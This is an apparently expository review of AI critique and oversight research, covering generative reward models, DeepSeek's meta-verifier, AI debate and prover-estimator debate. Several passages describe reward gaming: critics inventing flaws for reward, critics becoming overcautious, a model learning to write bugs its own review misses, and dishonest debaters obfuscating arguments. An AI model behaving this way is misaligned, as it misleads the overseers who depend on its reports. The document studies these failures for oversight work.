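OpenAI planned for raters to read CriticGPT's critique and then score the answer themselves. Without a rater, the critic has to give a numerical score itself. Researchers call such a critic a generative reward model, because it writes text before it gives a score. In one prompt from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the model writes a rationale of one or two sentences for each criterion and then awards 0, 0.5 or 1. A program can turn these numbers into a reward without using the rationale.

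Suppose a generative reward model assesses the "/safedir" function, outputs the criticism that a directory with a similar name passes the test, and gives a score of 0. Training would then make the answerer less likely to write that function. The effect would be the same if the reward model had instead output the false claim about "/etc/passwd" and given a score of 0.

Writing a critique first can still make the score more accurate. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, tested this at Meta with a method called Critic-RM. Like an ordinary reward model, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. If r is the score of an answer, the predicted probability that answer A is better than answer B is

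1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. In Critic-RM, each score depends on both the answer and the critique the model has just written about it.

The model being trained learned from critiques written by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, rather than by people. Llama wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10, and Yu and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if the preferred one had the higher average score. Llama then picked the best two critiques of each answer or, in another version, merged the critiques into summaries. In the first pass through this data, the model being trained learned only to write critiques. In the second, training shifted gradually to predicting the preferred answer, because reward models tend to overfit if they train on the same preferences for longer.

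An ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences scored 86.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Critic-RM scored 90.5% when it learned from the best two critiques and 89.6% when it learned from summaries. Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%, while accuracy on ordinary chat did not improve. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques of each answer raised the best overall result to 91.0%.

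Yu and colleagues also used Critic-RM to choose the best of 16 answers, and it chose better ones than the ordinary reward model did. They did not use its scores to train a model to write answers, which would be a harder test because a model in training can learn to exploit errors in the scores.

Critic-RM still depends on preference labels, many of them from people. Its first filter checks only whether the scores agree with those labels, so a false objection to the worse answer can pass as easily as a true one.

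### Rewarding a critic for better revisions

A critic's reward can instead depend on the revision that follows its critique. In *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues had one model answer a mathematics problem, a second criticise the answer, and the first revise it. An answer key showed whether each attempt was right. Training at this stage updated only the critic.

They first tried three rewards that depend on the revised answer:

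| First answer → revised answer | Reward for a right revision | Reward for the change | Reward for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards produced poor critics. With the first two, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the answerer to keep its answers unchanged. With the third, it became too aggressive, so the answerer corrected more mistakes but also changed more right answers to wrong ones.

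An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In it, 60% of answers are right, but the critic cannot tell which. If it urges a change, the answerer fixes 40% of the wrong answers and makes 40% of the right ones wrong. Under the first reward, the critic earns 0.6 on average by recommending no change and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by urging one. Under the third, it earns 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 by recommending no change and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.232 by urging one. Changing the reward therefore changes what the critic recommends when it is unsure, but does not help it tell which answers are right.

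As training went on, the critics gave more useful feedback, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lagged. They got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rewards depended on the answerer's revisions and not on the critic's own verdict.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 1 for a right revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The results for a model with 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, show the difference:

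| Critic | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts on first answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded for revisions (CTRL) | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* presented CTRL, a method that improved solutions to competitive programming problems. The critic trained by imitation achieves about half of Critique-RL's gain over using no critic, so the new rewards account for only part of that gain.

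The order of the stages seems to matter less than rewarding verdicts at all. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% on MATH with the full method. Skipping the first stage but keeping the verdict reward in the second lowered the score to 47.6%, and removing both the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage lowered it to 47.3%.

The method relies on an answer key, which is a very strong supervisor, although Xi and colleagues present it as a way to train critics without a stronger supervisor. It works best on tasks that have an answer key, where people least need a critic. For tasks without one, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes three substitutes, all of which use a model as judge. In the first, the judge scores the critique alone on six criteria, such as whether it is specific and faithful. In the second, the judge compares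 the answers before and after revision without seeing the critique. In the third, the judge sees everything and decides whether the critique identified a real weakness that the revision then fixed. Only the third can check whether the critique and the improvement are connected.

### Can a weak critic teach a stronger model?

If people are to supervise models more capable than themselves, a critic should be useful even when it could not have written the answer. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having small models criticise larger ones. The critic could suggest that the larger model had missed a condition or should check an extreme case, without having to solve the problem itself.

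A model with 3.8 billion parameters first criticised one with 14 billion. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% after revision. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

To measure the effect of bad critiques, the researchers reused ones that had led the answerer to turn a right answer into a wrong one. They gave the model 16 attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right:

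| Method | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers, no critique | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Revision after the weak model's critiques | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Revision after harmful critiques | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On the science questions, the harmful critiques eliminated the benefit. On IFEval, most of the gain remained, which suggests that much of it came from having a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test having the model revise its answer without a critique, so it is uncertain how much the critiques themselves contributed.

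The researchers then trained the larger model so that it would no longer need the critic. They used a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful as guidance. The second requirement is meant to remove vague comments that happened to come before a correct answer. But the first answer did not have to be wrong, so a critique could meet both requirements without having corrected anything.

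The researchers then used a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. Here the teacher and the student were the same model, but only the teacher had the critique in its input. Both received the student's original answer and predicted each next word, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If a critique includes advice to check an extreme case, the teacher may give more weight to words that begin such a check, and the student learns to do the same without the critique. After each round, the model wrote new answers and the weak critic critiqued them.

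On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed close to it. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The peak gain in science was about five questions, and getting it depends on stopping training at the right round. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training with weak critics improves instruction-following than that it improves scientific reasoning. The filter also used known correct answers, so the weak critic was not the only source of supervision.

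### Self-critique in Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes training on mathematics and code, where programs can check answers, and on creative writing and open-ended questions. For the latter two, K2 writes several answers, compares them in pairs and ranks them, and training favours the higher-ranked ones.

K2 compares the answers against rubrics, written lists of criteria. Some apply generally, such as clarity and staying on the subject. Others are meant to stop the model from winning by tricks, so an answer may not open by praising the user's question or explain why the answer itself is good. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request. Before this stage, K2 had learned to judge from preference datasets.

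During training, Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from the checkable tasks, expecting better judgement on those tasks to carry over to subjective ones. That is plausible for spotting faulty reasoning in a research report, but less so for judging whether a story is dull, because answers to mathematics problems contain no information about style.

Moonshot calls K2's role self-critique, but describes K2 as making comparisons and rankings rather than commenting on specific flaws. K2 is therefore closer to a judge than to a critic like CriticGPT.

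### DeepSeek's second verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model on proofs, where a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. They trained a verifier to write a critique listing the flaws in a proof, then score the proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. Mathematicians had graded a set of proofs on the same scale. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians' score.

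With this reward, the verifier could learn to match the experts' scores while still hallucinating flaws. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 for leaving out a step, the verifier earned the full reward by giving it 0.5, even if it criticized a different step that was sound.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a second model that reads the proof and the verifier's comments and checks whether the reported flaws exist. They trained it on comments that experts had graded. It gives 0 if all the reported flaws are false and 0.5 if only some are, and they multiply the verifier's reward by this number. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's comments, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also determined part of the reward, some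 of the rise could come from comments that merely satisfy it.

The verifier then trained the prover, the model that writes the proofs. The prover was also trained to assess its own proofs, because without special training it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward was 0.76 times the score for the proof plus 0.24 times the score for the self-assessment. A prover that wrote a worthless proof earned 0.24 if it accurately described what was wrong, and nothing if it called the proof perfect.

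As the prover improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so DeepSeek automated the grading too. The verifier assessed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each reported flaw was real. A proof received a low grade only if the vote confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring assessments, and a grade of 1 if the vote confirmed no flaws. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

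Repeated readings catch more flaws but also produce more false alarms, which the meta-verifier can remove. If one reading finds a certain flaw 30% of the time, eight independent readings find it at least once 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). In practice, readings by the same model are not fully independent, and repetition does not help with a flaw that the model never recognises.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. The final test is stronger evidence because mathematicians graded the proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It needed a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs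 of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof. The results show that the whole system worked, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

The meta-verifier partly restores the rebuttal, since it challenges false objections as a defender would. Its instructions limit it to that job, so it must accept a report of no flaws even when the proof has obvious errors. Unlike a defender, it was rewarded in training for matching the experts' grades, not for the proof surviving. The verifier also cannot reply to it. Saunders and colleagues had suggested training models to critique critiques with people judging the results, but no people judged them in DeepSeek's last rounds.

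Secondary accounts suggest that DeepSeek has since used generative reward models more widely. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that DeepSeek V4 uses one for hard-to-verify tasks, which reduces but does not eliminate the need for human annotation. According to BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long*, the same network learns to write answers and to assess them. Other developers still describe a role for people; *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, combines checkable rewards with human preferences.

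### Why OpenAI uses two critics

OpenAI also checks code automatically while training its programming models, but with a different critic from the Codex reviewer that programmers use. Trębacz and colleagues argue that false alarms are acceptable from the training critic but not from the reviewer.

Suppose a training check rejects 90% of wrong programs and, at random, 20% of correct ones. A correct program then receives an average reward of 0.8, and a wrong one 0.1. Training still strongly favours correct programs, and nobody has to investigate the false alarms.

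The two critics also have different information. A check during training can use extra details about the task that specify exactly what the program should do. The shipped reviewer often has to infer this from incomplete instructions and the surrounding code, so it may flag a deliberate choice as a bug.

False alarms in training are harmless only if they are fairly random. If the 20% of correct programs that the check rejects all use the same library, the model will learn to avoid that library. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily to pass its checker may write overly cautious or stylised code. If the same critic then reviewed that code for users, it would be unlikely to detect the problem.

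DeepSeek, by contrast, worked hard to remove false alarms from a critic used in training. Its prover revises proofs in response to reported flaws, and the automatic grading depends on whether those flaws are real. Inaccurate comments from a training critic are therefore acceptable only if nothing but its score is used.

The model that writes Codex's code also reviews it, so even a separate critic may still share the writer's weaknesses. OpenAI watches for signs that the model has learned to write errors that its own review misses. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But when they limited its reasoning, its ability to find known bugs declined faster in Codex's code than in human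 code.

### What is lost when nobody reads the critique

When no person reads the critiques, human judgement affects training only through the labels, answer keys and rubrics that people prepared earlier. If a critic finds a flaw that none of these cover, nobody learns of it or decides how much it matters.

Without human raters, there are also no people to filter out false objections, which was their main contribution when they worked with CriticGPT. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does some of this filtering. However, DeepSeek started the prover as a copy of the verifier and trained the verifier to also do the meta-verifier's job, so all three may miss the same errors.

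A mistaken standard can also spread further without human raters. Moonshot acknowledges that K2's rubrics may favour confident answers, because they reward decisiveness and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". A human rater could reject the objection that an answer was too hesitant because the question was uncertain. In automatic training, the same objection can lower the reward for every cautious answer before anyone examines the objection.

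Researchers can keep some contact with human reasons by testing critiques against them. *EnGRICH* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to turn people's written feedback on pairs of answers into checklists, mostly of three to seven points, and measured how many of those points a model's critique recovered. This test can reveal when a critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, but it gives no credit for finding a real flaw that the people missed.

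## Does adding a rebuttal improve on a single critique?

In experiments so far, rebuttals have made almost no difference to how often a judge reaches the right verdict. In the most direct test, published in May 2026, one independent critique helped a weaker judge about as much as a full debate did, though the test used models that had not been trained to debate. Rebuttals may matter more in training, because a critic gains less from inventing flaws when they can be rebutted.

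### One critique against a full debate

Elasky and colleagues gave a strong model either programming contest problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require a model to work out a rule from examples and produce a grid that follows it. The model proposed an answer, and a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, the judge, read all of this and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers checked the judge's decisions against hidden tests for the programming problems and known solutions for the puzzles.

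For comparison, the judge also assessed answers in a consultancy, with no critic. No model in either condition had to defend an assigned answer, which makes consultancy a fairer baseline here than in earlier studies.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves nearly everything. F1 combines precision and recall for one kind of verdict:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

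For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of rejections that are right, and recall is the share of wrong answers rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "wrong". Suppose two judges assess the same 100 answers, of which 70 are correct:

| | Judge who approves everything | More careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 70 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
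| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| F1 for "correct" | 82% | 86% |
| F1 for "wrong" | 0% | 67% |
| Macro-F1 | 41% | 76% |

Debate beat consultancy on three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The last three columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the answer for itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 | Checked: consultancy | Checked: one critique | Checked: full debate |
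|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Chance could explain the last two gains but not the first three. There were only 120 puzzles, however, so the true gains on them could be as small as about 6 points.

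Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. A second consultant did not have this effect. When two consultants each defended their own answer on the code problems, one judge did no better than with a single consultant and another did worse.

To find out what the rebuttals contributed, the researchers also showed the judge only the answer and the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. On 120 puzzles, 94% agreement means the rebuttals changed about seven verdicts.

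They then repeated the test on the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge and a simpler prompt. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge, original prompt | 66.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Weaker judge, simpler prompt | 74.6% | 77.4% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Stronger judge, original prompt | 80.1% | 80.5% | 84.7% | 83.7% |
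| Stronger judge, simpler prompt | 78.8% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 83.9% |

A full debate never scored higher than a single critique, and neither score changed much from row to row, though the other two columns changed a lot. The original prompt had told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which made the weaker judge reject many correct answers when there was no critic. About half of debate's 14-point gain on this pairing came from this effect, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt, and those gains may be too high for the same reason.

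### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic claims.

The first condition is that the critic must assess answers better than the judge does. This is easy to confuse with the more familiar condition that a model should be better at judging answers than at producing them, which held in all five pairings, including the two where debate had no effect. The familiar condition is not enough because the judge can also assess answers it could not have produced. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at assessing answers, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better.

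The second condition concerns what the judge does with an objection. The two judges that gained nothing checked far less often once a critic was involved, and tended to summarise the objection as one side's opinion. Both checked more often after a full debate than after a single critique, perhaps because of the rebuttals, but neither judge's verdicts improved.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, describe a case of each kind. In one, a contest problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program reported that no such tree exists only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. The smallest sum for three nodes is therefore 5, but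 the program would accept a request for 3. The judge had approved the program without the critic after trying the sample inputs, but with the critic it worked out the lower bound, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

In the other case, the program was right for every n from 1 upwards but wrong for n = 0, and the critic identified the error. The judge's table of checks showed the program handling zero as a special case, but the program had no such case. The judge rejected the critic's correct objection with high confidence, though tracing n = 0 through a short loop would have confirmed the error.

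These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether failing only one would block the benefit. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable.

The result also depends on the tasks having a clear right answer. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges approved 30% of the failing programs when they saw only the program and 90% after a debate. The researchers blamed the benchmark. They reviewed its 1,140 tasks and found ambiguous instructions, faulty tests or other problems in 646. Requests from real users are often ambiguous too.

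### Earlier debates, with and without hidden text

The first experiments on this question, in 2022, used human debaters and judges. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates about a reading passage made judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues got a clear benefit in 2023 with skilled human debaters and judges who could not see the text.

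*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) repeated that design with AI debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Debate helped both kinds of judge:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
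| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An opponent is particularly valuable when the judge cannot see the evidence. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that disproves it, but an opponent can quote that passage. When human judges got a consultancy wrong, it was usually because they had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

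These debates lasted three rounds so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. In the first round neither debater has seen the other's argument, so a one-round debate has opposing arguments but no rebuttal. When the researchers tried up to six rounds with AI judges, accuracy was highest after one or two, and the weakest judge got markedly worse after that.

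Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. These answers are impressions, not measurements of accuracy. However, in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to its opponent, so better rebuttals might have changed the verdict in some of them.

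Later in 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate generally beat consultancy. It also usually beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but when nothing was hidden, this advantage was small or absent. Cutting the debate from three turns to one had no significant effect. The researchers called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but added that training might teach models to use the later turns better.

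The two conditions Elasky and colleagues give fit some of these earlier results, though they do not try to explain them. On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, was more accurate without debate. So was Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, perhaps because it could not follow or check the arguments.

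### Critiques of critiques

A third party can also comment on a critique without taking either side. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging that judgement is easier still.

In their first experiment, 32 graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 per subject. Some answered the questions directly. Others read two of these answers, compared them and chose an answer of their own, which was the critique. A critique of a critique did the same with two critiques, and two of the subjects had a third level. Each level takes more work in total, so the researchers also calculated how well a majority vote at each lower level would do with about as much work as the third level requires:

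| Stage | Mathematics | Mathematics, by vote | English | English, by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Critique of a critique | 90.6% | 91.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Third level | 93.8% | 93.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

Most of the rise in mathematics from 66% to 94% comes from having more people work on each question, since a vote among several direct answers already reaches 86%. The last step beats a vote among critiques of critiques by less than three percentage points, which is fewer than two questions.

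For scalable oversight, the more relevant experiment had people judge the work of AI models on questions that the models answered better than they did. The people first answered alone, then with two AI answers to read, then with two AI critiques as well, and so on:

| What the person reads | Mathematics, 7B model | Mathematics, 72B model | English, 7B model | English, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
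| The question only | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Two AI answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| AI critiques as well | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| AI critiques of critiques as well | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the AI answers helped most. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three of the four columns, but adding critiques of critiques lowered it in three. If these sets also had 64 questions, each change after the second row is a difference of at most five questions. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer two levels of criticism to one.

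AI judges gained even less. In most cases, the models' critiques and critiques of critiques were no more accurate than their first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B compared one right and one wrong answer, it ended up choosing the right one only 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance. These models are much weaker than those Elasky and colleagues used. They were also criticising their own work, so the critic had no advantage over the judge.

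Wen, Lou and colleagues point out that their method is not a zero-sum game, since the person at each level can reject both critiques or accept the points on which the critiques agree. No participant has a reason to defend the answer, so their results are better evidence about second opinions than about rebuttals.

### Why it may matter that someone can reply

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a judge needs to read the rebuttals by removing them from debates between models that had not learned to debate. In training, the prospect of a rebuttal could also change what the critic writes.

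An example with invented numbers shows why a rebuttal could matter even if judges rarely need it. In the example, training gives a critic 1 point whenever the judge rejects an answer and 0.1 points for admitting that it found no flaw. If the answer is sound but a false objection would convince the judge 40% of the time, inventing a flaw earns 0.4 points on average, four times as much as honesty. If a defender changes the judge's mind in four out of five of those cases, inventing a flaw earns only 0.08 points, and the critic does better to admit that it found nothing. Once critics have stopped inventing flaws, removing the rebuttals would change few verdicts, but that would not show how critics would behave if they had been trained without rebuttals.

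The critics in the experiment also left a defender little to rebut, because they mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented objections to correct ones. A defender might have been more useful with CriticGPT, which hallucinated bugs often enough that people working with it had to filter them out.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an audience member asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate people. Julian Michael, the speaker, answered that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point this out. He also described an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama model to debate against itself. As the model got better at winning, the judge became more accurate, which did not happen to a significant extent with consultancy. This result supports training with an opponent, but it does not separate the effect of the opponent's first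 argument from that of the replies.

Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals can help. They write that a pessimist might conclude that rebuttals add nothing and that developers should train only single-turn critics, while an optimist might think that current models can't yet use later rounds well but would learn to if training rewarded it.

### Disputes that take several steps

On a contest problem, one input that makes the program fail settles the matter. Other disputes take longer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large pull request in which one debater wrote the code and the other reviews it:

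1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, where the code calls a library function.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up a version number. After step 1, the judge would have had to understand the function or run it, and running it on the judge's own computer could have given the wrong result because of the same version difference.

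A very good critic might have mentioned the version in its first comment, but it would have had to foresee the author's defence. A critic that tries to answer every possible defence in advance will write very long critiques. The author could instead explain all of the code in enough detail to leave no objection, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because an argument that people can check may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own computation is short. A debate avoids this by expanding only the part in dispute.

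More rounds also give a dishonest debater more opportunities to mislead the judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or made an ambiguous statement early and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers added rules to prevent this, including a form of cross-examination. In a debate between models, it would work by saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a claim. The opponent could later ask that copy what the claim meant, and the copy would not know how the debate had developed since. A dishonest debater would therefore have to commit to the details early or risk contradicting itself.

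### Flaws that neither side can find

The rules did not solve a harder problem in the same experiments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a serious mistake that the opponent could not find. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Prime numbers give a simple example. A fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its divisors, and for some such numbers no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that one of these numbers is prime, arguing that it has no divisor below a certain point and none above it. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to find a divisor to say which. Alice can keep splitting the range into smaller parts, and nearly every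 part Bob picks will contain no divisor.

In the earlier debate about the number of primes below one million, Bob could always choose the false half because he could count the primes in each half. The theoretical result that debate can settle very hard questions also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. In both cases, one debater says every step is probably sound and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is 1%. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they believed many important decisions depend on arguments too long or too fragile to check in this way.

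A single critique has the same problem. A critic that detects that an answer is wrong but cannot locate the mistake cannot give the rater a specific criticism, much like the models that detected flaws in summaries without explaining them.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice must then pick one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from that claim until it reaches one a person can judge.

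Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but gives no chance that all ten are true, so he can reject the conclusion without identifying the false claim.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses in proportion to it if she gets it wrong. Suppose she picks a claim at random and says Bob's probability of 90% is too low. If the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, Bob was off by 0.1 and she gains 0.1. If it is false, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She can expect to profit only if she knows something about where the flaw is, and an obfuscated argument works only if nobody knows that.

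Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can on average match any dishonest Alice without using vastly more computation than she does. The proof works only if Alice splits each claim into just a few parts. One factor in the bound on Bob's computation is 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten.

The method also rejects some correct answers. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is not stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, there could always be one wrong step, and the conclusion would then never follow.

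The paper contrasts this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, in a case where two-thirds of them did. To overturn that majority, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that so many are wrong is at most 4%, however many studies there are. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem incorrect. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof.

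In the pull-request example, Alice would have to supply enough overlapping tests that the case for her code does not depend on any single one. If her code is correct but she can only defend it with a long chain of reasoning, Bob can win by giving low probabilities to many of the steps.

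## When do critiques mislead the people who read them?

A critique can mislead its reader by reporting a flaw that doesn't exist or by missing a real one. In code review today, missed flaws are probably the bigger problem. Companies have worked hard to reduce false comments, and programmers can check the comments they receive, but they have no comment to check when the model misses a bug. Missed flaws are especially hard to guard against when the same model writes and reviews the code, because it may misunderstand the same thing both times.

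### False comments

Models tend to find fault with correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models asked to judge whether correct and buggy programs met their requirements frequently rejected the correct ones. More elaborate prompts, such as asking for an explanation or a fix, could make this worse and produce persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts. This is a concern for critique models because a critique consists largely of an explanation and often includes a fix.

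Other false comments come from missing information. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists two common gaps: undocumented facts about the project, and relevant code outside the pull request that the AI reviewer overlooks.

An example from GitHub shows how convincing the second kind can be. A pull request changes how a shop's program caches its products (keeps copies to avoid looking them up each time). Three AI reviewers all report that the code gives the expiry time in seconds when the cache expects milliseconds. Two also report that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache, and one warns that the program will crash if a product doesn't exist. The first two bugs are real, but the third isn't, because a file outside the pull request already handles missing products. A programmer reading only the changed lines would have no reason to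 doubt the warning.

Believing a reviewer who wrongly says that a check is missing does little harm, since the programmer only adds an unnecessary check. But accepting a mistaken objection to a correct expiry time would create a bug. Accepting a comment is also often quicker than refuting it, because the programmer can add a check in a minute but may have to search the whole program to find out that it isn't needed.

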